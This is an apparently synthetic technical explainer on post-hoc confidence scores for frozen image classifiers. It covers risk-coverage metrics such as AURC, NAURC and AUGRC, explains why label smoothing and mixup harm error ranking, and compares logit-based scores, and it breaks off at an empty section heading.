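# Post-hoc confidence estimators: scoring a frozen classifier's predictions without retraining it

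## What does it mean to replace a classifier's confidence estimator?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its confidence estimator is the function that scores each prediction, with higher scores for predictions that are more likely to be correct. A neural network's built-in confidence score is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. Post-hoc methods replace this score after training. They leave the network's weights and predictions unchanged and compute a new score from its outputs or internal activations. The new score is meant to be better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, so that someone who acts only on the top-ranked predictions makes fewer mistakes.

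Suppose a picture archive uses EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. The archive publishes the confident labels unchecked, sends the doubtful photographs to a person, and tolerates 2% errors among the unchecked labels. If it uses the network's own probability as the confidence score, no cut-off meets that target. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that the error rate among accepted predictions never falls below 5% and rises again towards the strictest cut-offs. They then tuned a different score on the same outputs, without retraining the network, and reached 2% at a cut-off that accepts 55.3% of the photographs. Out of 1,000 photographs, the archive would publish 553 labels automatically, about 11 of them wrong, and send the other 447 photographs to a person. Changing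 the score leaves every label the same and changes only the order in which the labels qualify for publication.

### The prediction and the score

The arrangement in the archive is an instance of selective classification: accept a prediction if its confidence passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. Formally it is a pair $(h, g)$, where $h$ is the classifier and $g$ the confidence estimator, together with a threshold $t$:

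$$(h,g)(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge t\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Replacing the confidence estimator means substituting another function $g'$ for $g$ while keeping $h$. The threshold is a separate component. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the usual way to set it, which is to compute the scores on hold-out data (examples not used in training) and take the percentile that gives the desired share of accepted predictions. Any statistical guarantees a method offers concern how the threshold is set.

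In a neural network $h$ and $g$ normally come from the same numbers. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$\sigma_k(z)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j}},$$

and the largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. It is the usual baseline, and for a good reason: if the softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the classes given the input, no other score would do better at minimising errors among accepted predictions. Trained networks do not meet that condition exactly, which leaves room for other scores. Some use the logits differently. Others go further back, to the features, the internal activations of the network, most often those of the layer just before the logits.

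Two scores can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose one image has logits (4, 2, 2, 2) and another has (4, 2.5, −3, −3). The network picks the first class for both. The MSP is 0.71 for the first image and 0.82 for the second, so the second looks safer. The logit margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest, is 2 for the first image and 1.5 for the second, so the first looks safer. If only one prediction can be accepted, the choice of score determines which image goes to the person. Neither score is right in general, so which one ranks better has to be tested empirically, using a measure of ranking quality.

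### The risk-coverage curve and its area

Take a test set of $N$ labelled examples, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction on example $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold $t$, coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\phi(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb 1[g(x_i)\ge t],\qquad R(t)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb 1[g(x_i)\ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbb 1[g(x_i)\ge t]}.$$

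Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the selective risk equals the classifier's error rate whichever confidence score is used, so all post-hoc curves for one frozen classifier meet at the right-hand end. A user can cap the risk and take as much coverage as that allows, as the archive does, or fix the coverage, for example because the number of reviewers is limited, and take the lowest risk available at that coverage.

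Benchmarks usually want one number for the whole curve, and the most common is its area, the AURC. Sort the predictions from most to least confident, write $R_k$ for the error rate among the first $k$, and average:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k.$$

Lower values are better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this form and handles tied scores by taking the expected error rate under a random order within the tie, so the order of the examples in a file does not affect the result.

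Suppose there are five predictions, one of them wrong, and the wrong one has the third-highest confidence. The running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and their average is 0.157. By itself this figure is hard to read. The best possible ranking puts the error last, which gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 and an AURC of 0.04. A random ranking gives 0.2 on average, the plain error rate. Cattelan and Silva proposed the normalised AURC, or NAURC, to place a result between these two marks:

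$$\text{NAURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{R-\text{AURC}^*},$$

where $\text{AURC}^*$ is the value for the perfect ranking and $R$ the error rate at full coverage. Perfect is 0 and random is 1. Here the result is (0.157 − 0.04)/(0.2 − 0.04), or 0.73. The scale does not stop at 1: had the one error been the most confident of the five predictions, the NAURC would be 2.6.

Nothing in this calculation used the scores themselves. Say they were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. The wrong prediction is still third, the running error rates are the same, and so are the AURC and the NAURC. A cut-off of 0.75 has to become 0.5625, and then it accepts exactly the same two predictions. The same holds for any strictly increasing function of the scores. A post-hoc method that only stretches or squeezes the scale therefore gains nothing by these measures.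 To gain anything it has to make predictions change places, and some wrong ones must drop below right ones. (Squaring does alter how the scores read as probabilities. Their mean falls from 0.70 to 0.51 while the accuracy is 0.80, and that kind of mismatch is the business of calibration.)

### What each number leaves out

AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, trained the same 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes, and scored both with MSP. The AURC was 0.0095 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0891 on CIFAR-100, a ninefold gap. But the accuracies were 94.3% and 73.3%, and even a perfect ranking has a higher AURC when the classifier makes more errors. For a large test set with error rate $r$, a perfect ranking's AURC is close to $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$,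 which is 0.0017 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.039 for the CIFAR-100 network. The formula above gives NAURCs of about 0.14 and 0.22, so most of the ninefold gap came from the difference in accuracy. An older correction, the excess AURC, only subtracts $\text{AURC}^*$ and still leaves a sixfold difference here.

NAURC does not reflect a classifier's overall error rate. A classifier that is wrong 40% of the time can have a better NAURC than one that is wrong 5% of the time, but that is not a reason to deploy it. Error AUROC also ignores the overall error rate. It is the chance that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. In the five-prediction example, two of the four correct predictions have higher confidence than the error, so error AUROC is 0.5.

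Error AUROC also does not depend on how many errors there are, which can make a confidence score look better than it is when errors are rare. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) discusses this imbalance between right and wrong predictions and adds a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class. In the CIFAR-10 run of Zhu and colleagues, error AUROC was 0.90, but the precision-recall area for errors was only 0.40. A reviewer checking that network's least confident predictions would find many that were correct.

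Error AUROC can also mislead when the scores being compared come from classifiers trained differently. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that alters the classifier also changes which errors it makes, so each method is tested on a different set of errors. A method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect and achieve a higher AUROC as a result. Post-hoc comparisons on one frozen network avoid this problem because every score is tested on the same errors.

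The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of errors accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions. For the CIFAR-10 network just mentioned, it was 43%, even though the AUROC was 0.90. FPR95 doesn't describe performance at any other threshold, and it depends on which event counts as positive. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting misclassified inputs, counts rejecting an error as a true positive. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of correct predictions rejected in order to catch 95% of the errors. In the five-prediction example, the first convention gives 1, because accepting all four correct predictions means accepting the error too. The second gives 0.5, because rejecting the error means also rejecting the two correct predictions below it. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as FPR95, while AUROC is the same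 under both conventions.

All these measures count every error alike, whether it confuses two breeds of terrier or overlooks a tumour. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that two systems with the same pattern of right and wrong answers down the ranking have the same AURC, even if one makes its confident mistakes on cases where errors matter more. When two risk-coverage curves cross, the better score depends on the operating point, so a summary of the whole curve may also disagree with the result at the one point a user cares about. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compared a raw score with a margin on rare-disease tasks. In one setting, the margin did better over the whole curve, while the raw score did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although there were too few data to establish either difference.

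Finally, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual estimate of AURC from a finite test set is in general biased, though it converges quickly as the set grows. The bias hardly matters for a benchmark of 45,000 images, but it can matter for medical data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) works with 917 images and cites this problem as one reason to report AURC separately for each split of the data instead of one pooled figure.

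### The case against AURC

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC in 2022 as the field's main measure because it assesses accuracy and ranking together in one score. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a team that included three of the same researchers, withdrew the recommendation. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors.

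The weights are easy to work out. An error at position $t$ in the ranking enters every running error rate from the $t$-th onwards, so it adds

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac1k$$

to the AURC. At the top of the list that sum includes the large terms 1, 1/2 and 1/3; further down it does not. Zhou and colleagues derive the large-sample version: an error counts with weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with equal or lower confidence. The weights average to 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9.

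Traub and colleagues trace this to the denominator of selective risk. Dividing by the number of accepted predictions is right for a user at a fixed threshold, who wants to know how far to trust a prediction that has passed. Averaged over all thresholds, it lets the strictest ones, where only a handful of predictions remain, dominate the total. Their alternative divides by $N$ throughout. The resulting generalised risk is the chance that an input ends up both accepted and wrong, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. Writing $a$ for accuracy, they show that

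$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC ranges from 0 to 1/2. It is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence.

Moving the single error of the five-prediction example through all five positions shows how the measures differ.

| Position of the error | AURC | NAURC | Error AUROC | AUGRC | FPR95 (share of errors accepted) |
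|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.457 | 2.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.040 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

AUGRC falls by 0.04 at each step, while AURC falls by 0.2 at the first step and by 0.05 at the last. In the third row, the error is in the middle, and error AUROC and AUGRC are exactly what a random ranking would give on average. Yet the NAURC of 0.73 is comfortably better than random. The average that defines "random" includes the first position, where an error raises AURC the most, so an error in the middle scores better than that average.

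With more than one error, the ranking of two confidence scores can depend on the metric. For example, if two of six predictions are wrong and the errors rank first and last by confidence, AURC is 0.436. If the errors rank third and fourth, AURC is 0.261. Error AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

The effect also appears in real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones shaped its curve up to about 27% coverage. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring noise in the test set. NAURC has the same problems because, for a given classifier, it is just AURC shifted and rescaled.

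The objection is sound for averages over thresholds, but it is weaker for a user who will accept only a small fraction of predictions, those with very high confidence. A mistake among those predictions is disastrous for that user, so it is reasonable for a measure to penalize it heavily, provided the label is correct.

The dispute is also simpler for post-hoc methods. *One Score, Two Decisions* notes that when two scores share one frozen predictor, accuracy is the same for both. The formula above then makes AUGRC a linear function of error AUROC, so the two measures must rank the scores in the same order. On a single frozen classifier, then, AURC, excess AURC and NAURC agree with one another, and error AUROC and AUGRC agree with each other. When the two groups disagree, the cause is usually a small number of confident errors. A study that reports both AURC and error AUROC lets readers see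 such a disagreement.

### Other names for the task, and the families of methods

The literature has several names for nearly the same task. Zhu and colleagues call it failure prediction and treat misclassification detection and selective classification as synonyms; Cattelan and Silva also regard them as essentially one problem. In selective classification, a more accurate classifier is a legitimate way to lower the risk, whereas in misclassification detection only the ranking of predictions matters. This difference disappears once the classifier is frozen. Two neighbouring tasks differ more. Out-of-distribution detection usually means identifying inputs from classes the network never learned, rather than wrong predictions, and Jaeger and colleagues criticise work that promises to detect wrong predictions but tests only the detection of unknown classes. Learning to defer, as Ruggieri and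 Pugnana describe it, includes the human expert's own errors and costs in the objective, while selective risk leaves them out. Under selective risk, sending a photograph in the archive to the person only reduces coverage, even if the person then gets it wrong.

Post-hoc methods can be grouped by the information they use. The simplest use only the network's outputs, as MSP, the logit margin and the scores in *DOCTOR* do. Others learn from labelled mistakes. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026) trains a small additional network on the frozen features of a music classifier, with a target computed from the true labels. Distance methods compare the features of a new input with those of known examples. *ShiftGuard* tests one such method, and *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) takes a related approach using activations from inside the network. The last group runs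 the frozen network several times on slightly altered copies of an input and scores how stable its prediction is. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares this approach with plain MSP.

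## Why can an accurate classifier be poor at ranking its own errors?

A classifier's prediction is correct when the true class has the largest logit for that image, so accuracy depends only on comparisons within each image. Ranking predictions requires comparing confidence scores across images, which a network can do poorly even if it is very accurate. Comparing its ranking with the one produced by the best possible score helps show how poor it is.

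### The ideal score

Chow's rule, from 1970, gives the simplest answer. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a right one has no loss, and abstaining has a loss $c$ between 0 and 1. If the predicted class has true probability $P$ given the input, accepting the prediction has an expected loss of $1-P$, so accepting is worthwhile when $P\ge 1-c$, the form that Zhu and colleagues use. Changing $c$ moves the threshold but not the order of the predictions, so ranking by $P$ is best for every $c$. It is also best at every coverage, because the expected number of errors among the accepted predictions is the sum of their values of $1-P$, and accepting those with the largest $P$ first minimizes that sum. If the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities, $P$ is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

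Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive a more general answer from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the lemma states, the rule that accepts the fewest errors is to accept when

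$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\ge\gamma$$

for a suitable threshold $\gamma$. Any strictly increasing function of this ratio gives the same ranking and is equally good.

This follows from an exchange argument. Any other rule that rejects the same share of correct predictions must replace some of the inputs the ratio rule accepts with others that contain the same amount of correct predictions. The inputs it removes have ratios of at least $\gamma$, and the ones it adds have lower ratios, so the added inputs contain more errors for the same amount of correct predictions. The conclusion also holds when the user fixes the coverage instead, as users usually do in selective classification. A rule with the same coverage and fewer accepted errors would also accept more correct predictions, and the lemma rules out a rule that is better than the ratio rule on both measures.

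Bayes' rule links the two answers. Write $q(x)$ for the chance that the prediction on $x$ is correct and $a$ for the classifier's accuracy. Then

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

Accuracy is a constant, so $q(x)$ increases with the density ratio. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy, and one kind of image makes up 10% of its correct predictions but only 2% of its errors. For these images, the ratio is 5, the odds of a correct prediction are 4 × 5 = 20 to 1, and $q$ is about 0.95. If the MSP equals $q(x)$ at every input, it is an increasing function of the ratio and therefore optimal. This condition, top-class calibration at every input, is weaker than the one in Chow's rule because the probabilities of the other classes can be wrong. The MSP can also rank well while being too high or too low at every input, as long as it increases with $q(x)$.

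The usual calibration measures compare average confidence with accuracy over groups of predictions, not at every input, so a model can score well on them and still rank its errors poorly. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) imagine two models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but a constant score cannot separate errors from correct predictions. The second is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. These confidences are poor probability estimates, but they rank the predictions perfectly, so an investor who acts only on those scored 0.6 never makes a mistake. Error AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. AURC,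 where lower is better, is about 0.05 for the first and 0.23 for the second, favouring the first because of its higher accuracy.

### Accurate networks with poor rankings

Some real networks show a less extreme mismatch between accuracy and error ranking. Galil and colleagues scored 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with MSP. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network in the picture archive, had the lowest error AUROC, which Cattelan and Silva put at 0.77. The best network in the benchmark, a vision transformer (ViT), reached 0.885. A ViT processes an image as a sequence of patches.

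EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate rises at the strictest cut-offs because its most confident predictions are wrong more often than the ones just below them. A smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, is less accurate and has a worse AURC, but its error rate is under 5% at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never gets that low. If MSP is the only available score, an archive that needs very reliable labels would do better with ViT-B/32-SAM.

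Accuracy is not consistently related to ranking in the benchmark. As networks became larger and more accurate, error AUROC improved in the DLA family of architectures but worsened in the XCiT family. The amount of training data does not explain the differences either. ViT-B/32-SAM had no pretraining on a larger dataset. Plex L, a large modified ViT designed partly to give good uncertainty estimates, was pretrained on 4 billion images and reached an error AUROC of 0.877, but 18 ViTs pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k did better. Other training regimes produced ViTs with unremarkable rankings.

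Cattelan and Silva's results for MNASNet, a compact image classifier, also point towards training. From the smallest of its four sizes to the largest, accuracy is 68%, 71%, 73% and 76%, while NAURC is 0.22, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.33. Neither size nor accuracy explains why NAURC rises, falls and rises again, and the architecture is essentially the same throughout, so the training recipe is the most plausible cause.

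### Too confident, or not confident enough?

Overconfidence is the usual explanation for bad confidence scores, and training could plausibly cause it. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up its logits. Cattelan and Silva initially hypothesised that this inflation would be worst in regions the network had overfitted, and that very large logits would therefore indicate likely errors.

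In experiments on 84 ImageNet classifiers, those that gave many predictions a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already, which contradicts the hypothesis that overconfidence causes poor ranking. The less confident classifiers tended to rank badly and to improve most when a different score replaced MSP. EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, was right more often than its probabilities implied. Galil and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger benchmark when they tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted constant. The networks whose ranking improved mostly had a constant below 1, which makes the probabilities more confident.

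But a uniform lack of confidence leaves the ranking unchanged, so the shortfall has to be uneven. Cattelan and Silva suggest that it comes from probability spread over classes that are not serious candidates. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest,

$$\frac{1}{\text{MSP}}=1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}+\sum_{j=3}^{C}e^{-(z_1-z_j)}.$$

On ImageNet the last sum has 998 terms, so small contributions add up. Suppose one image has a top logit of 8, a runner-up at 2 and all other classes at 0. Its MSP is 0.75, because a quarter of the probability goes to the 998 irrelevant classes. A second image has a top logit of 8, a runner-up at 6.8 and the rest at −3. Its MSP is 0.76. MSP ranks the second prediction higher, even though only the second has a close rival. Small contributions also add up in real classifiers. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the weight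 of the runner-up.

### What label smoothing does

Label smoothing deliberately creates this kind of spread during training. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and divides it equally among all $C$ classes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Without smoothing, widening the gap between the true class's logit and the rest always reduces the loss. With these smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 9.1. Label smoothing discourages overfitting and often improves accuracy. It is so common on ImageNet that some researchers use it without mentioning it in their papers.

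Even so, a network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank well. Its MSP would be $(1-\alpha)P+\alpha/C$, which increases with $P$. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, argue that the harm arises because networks fit some inputs better than others. They subtract the gradient of the ordinary loss from that of the smoothed loss to see what smoothing adds to each training step. For the largest logit, with $P_{\text{error}}$ the true chance that the prediction is wrong, the difference is

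$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal L_{\text{LS}}-\mathcal L_{\text{CE}})}{\partial z_{\max}}=\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive difference pushes the largest logit down. The term $\alpha/C$ is the same for every logit, so it has no effect on the softmax. The remaining term pushes hardest when the prediction is probably right and weakens as an error becomes more likely, so correct predictions lose confidence while wrong ones largely keep it. For one labelled training image, with $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the difference is 0.0999 if the prediction is correct and −0.0001 if it is wrong.

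This argument concerns training steps and does not prove that the finished network will behave the same way on new images, so Xia and colleagues examined images outside the training set. Among predictions with the same MSP, a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) trained with label smoothing had larger top logits on its errors than on its correct predictions. Without label smoothing, the top logits had roughly the same distribution for both. The smoothed network's logits therefore contain information about errors that MSP discards, and normalising the logits recovers much of it.

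To measure the effect of label smoothing, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, along with a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, and varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at high coverage but increased it as coverage fell, and stronger smoothing did more harm. At a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had a coverage close to zero. In one street scene, the smoothed and unsmoothed networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one ranked the mistake among its most confident predictions. The effect was weaker on small tables of customer data, perhaps because such data are easier to fit.

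If uneven fit is the cause, smoothing should do more damage on images unlike the training data. The test mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions (9,088).

| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | ResNet-50: errors on photographs | ResNet-50: errors on sketches | ResNet-50: total error rate | ViT-S-16: total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
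| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

For the ResNet-50, accepted errors nearly tripled on photographs and rose almost ninefold on sketches between no smoothing and the strongest setting. Part of the increase on sketches came from accepting more of them, 2,362 instead of 1,148, but the error rate among accepted sketches also rose, from 6.4% to 27.4%.

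### Mixup, and how much these causes explain

Mixup also softens the training targets. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% lorry gets a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for lorry. The network is rarely trained on a target of 1, so it learns to be less confident. Because the partner image is random, the remaining probability is shared among all the classes over many blends, much as in label smoothing.

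Zhu and colleagues compared both techniques with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using the same 110-layer network as in the earlier results. The false positives in FPR95 here are errors that were accepted.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC | Error AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.0095 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.0163 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.0259 | 0.81 | 46% |

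Mixup made the network more accurate but raised its AURC by 70%. FPR95 improved slightly on this and the two other architectures in the study, even though error AUROC fell on all three. So mixup harmed the ranking among the more confident predictions, where EfficientNet-V2-XL also fails, but did no harm near full coverage. The networks were trained differently and make different errors, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable. The harm from mixup also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the same architecture's error AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.846, while label smoothing lowered it to 0.824.

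Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to losing information about how hard each example is. Lowering confidence across the whole training set can give an easy image and a hard one the same score, even though their chances of being classified correctly differ. This explanation fits mixup, where the target depends on the blending proportion, regardless of how recognisable the object in each image is. Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their experiments to isolate the effect of label smoothing, so whether mixup also suppresses correct predictions more than wrong ones is an open question.

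Soft targets are not always harmful. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities, almost always improved error AUROC, even when the teacher ranked its own errors badly. A teacher's probabilities vary from image to image and can be flatter for ambiguous pictures. The harm therefore probably comes from softening that ignores how difficult the image is, though none of these studies directly compares the two kinds of softening.

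Xia and colleagues also object that underconfidence does not explain why some wrong predictions rank above correct ones, since a network can be underconfident on average and still be too confident in its errors relative to its correct predictions. The objection is fair. Probability spread over unlikely classes can reorder predictions, but Cattelan and Silva did not show that it affects correct predictions more than wrong ones. The gradient argument explains why this difference arises under label smoothing.

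It is less certain how much of EfficientNet-V2-XL's failure comes from label smoothing. The public training code for EfficientNet-V2 uses it, as does the code for ConvNeXt and Swin, two other families that rank their errors poorly for their accuracy. But the EfficientNet-V2 recipe also includes mixup, and none of these studies retrained the network without one or the other. Galil and colleagues list label smoothing in the training of some of the best vision transformers, which could have made them counterexamples, but Xia and colleagues found no sign of it in those networks' original papers and code.

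## How much can be recovered from the logits alone?

Scores that use only the logits are the easiest post-hoc methods to apply, because they need no extra pass through the network and no access to its internals. Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 such scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Some of the scores are fixed formulas, and others have one or two constants to tune on hold-out data. The best scores ranked errors considerably better than MSP on 58 of the classifiers, but none made a useful difference on the other 26.

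### Fixed scores

For a given image, $z_1$ is the largest logit, $z_2$ is the second largest, and so on, and $p_k$ is the softmax probability corresponding to $z_k$. MSP is then $p_1$. The table shows six alternatives to MSP and their values for two inputs to a classifier with 1,000 classes. Input A has logits of 7 and 2, and the other 998 are 0. Input B has logits of 8 and 7, and the other 998 are −2.

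| Score | Formula | Input A | Input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $p_1$ | 0.52 | 0.71 | B |
| Softmax margin | $p_1-p_2$ | 0.52 | 0.45 | A |
| Logit margin | $z_1-z_2$ | 5 | 1 | A |
| Max logit | $z_1$ | 7 | 8 | B |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ | −3.99 | −0.93 | B |
| Negative Gini index | $\sum_k p_k^2-1$ | −0.73 | −0.43 | B |
| Energy (sign reversed) | $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 7.65 | 8.35 | B |

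The scores disagree because the probability outside the predicted class is distributed differently in the two inputs. In input A, no single class comes close to the predicted one, but the 998 classes with a logit of zero have a combined probability of 47%. In input B, the runner-up has 26% and the other 998 classes have only 3% combined. If the softmax outputs were true probabilities, the prediction would be wrong 48% of the time on A and 29% on B, so MSP would rank them correctly. But if the probability spread across A's 998 classes is mostly an artefact of training, the prediction on A is safer and the two margins rank them correctly.

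Entropy is the most affected by the tail of low-probability classes. About 91% of input A's entropy comes from the 998 classes whose logits are zero. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, where probability spread over many classes seems to be the problem, negative entropy has a NAURC of 0.60, even worse than MSP's 0.44.

Max logit and energy have a different weakness. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, so the training loss doesn't determine their overall level. If every logit of input A increases by 2, its largest logit rises from 7 to 9 and overtakes B's, although A's probabilities are the same. Its energy also rises by 2. Energy equals $z_1-\log p_1$, so if two predictions have the same largest logit, the one with the lower MSP gets the higher energy score. In *DOCTOR*'s experiments, energy had an error AUROC of 0.911 on CIFAR-10 and 0.787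 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.938 and 0.869 for MSP. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses a toy example to argue that a single logit is not a sensible confidence score. The larger study supports this, since the raw max logit did not improve NAURC by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 networks.

A 1990 system for reading handwritten zip codes used the logit margin, and this is the earliest real-world use of a post-hoc score for selective classification that Cattelan and Silva could find.

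How much the choice of score matters depends on the number of classes. With two classes, $p_2=1-p_1$, so MSP, both margins, entropy and the Gini index are all monotonic functions of $p_1$ and give the same ranking. With ten classes the rankings can differ, though often not by much. On one CIFAR-10 network, *ShiftGuard* reports an error AUROC of 0.9230 for MSP, 0.9233 for entropy and 0.9235 for a logistic regression combining the two.

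### The two scores in DOCTOR

*DOCTOR* proposes two rules for rejecting a prediction, $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$. In the version that sees only the network's outputs, both turn out to be scores from the table. Write $\hat g=\sum_k p_k^2$, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax distribution agree. With a threshold $\gamma$, the rules are

$$D_\alpha:\ \text{reject if } 1-\hat g>\gamma\,\hat g,\qquad D_\beta:\ \text{reject if } 1-p_1>\gamma\,p_1.$$

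Collecting terms shows that $D_\alpha$ accepts when $\hat g\ge 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is a cut-off on the Gini index, and that $D_\beta$ accepts when $p_1\ge 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is a cut-off on MSP. At $\gamma=1$ both cut-offs are 0.5. Input A passes $D_\beta$ with $p_1=0.52$ but fails $D_\alpha$ with $\hat g=0.27$, while input B passes both.

The case for $D_\alpha$ is that it uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. *DOCTOR* supports this with upper and lower bounds on the true chance of error in terms of $\hat g$, plus a term for how far the softmax outputs are from the true probabilities. When that term is zero, however, MSP is already the ideal score. $\hat g$ also can't differ much from MSP, since it always lies between $p_1^2$ and $p_1$.

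The published results seem to favour DOCTOR's rules more than this algebra allows, but they may be unreliable. On CIFAR-10, *DOCTOR* lists an AUROC of 68.5% for $D_\beta$ and 93.8% for MSP, although the two produce the same ranking. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical error, because the AUROCs came from a limited number of thresholds, spaced differently for each rule. Other rows of the same results support this explanation. On Amazon fashion reviews, $D_\beta$ beats MSP by 2.3 points, when the two should tie. On IMDb film reviews, which have only two classes, $D_\alpha$, $D_\beta$ and MSP should all tie, yet MSP trails by 0.7 points. The advantage of $D_\alpha$ over MSP on the four image datasets is at most 0.2 points, much smaller than these discrepancies. Across the 84 ImageNet networks, where the AUROC and AURC calculations used every possible threshold, the Gini index never improved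 NAURC by more than 0.01.

DOCTOR also has a version that nudges the input along a gradient before scoring it. That version needs access to the network and a second pass through it, so the equivalence does not apply.

### Lowering the temperature

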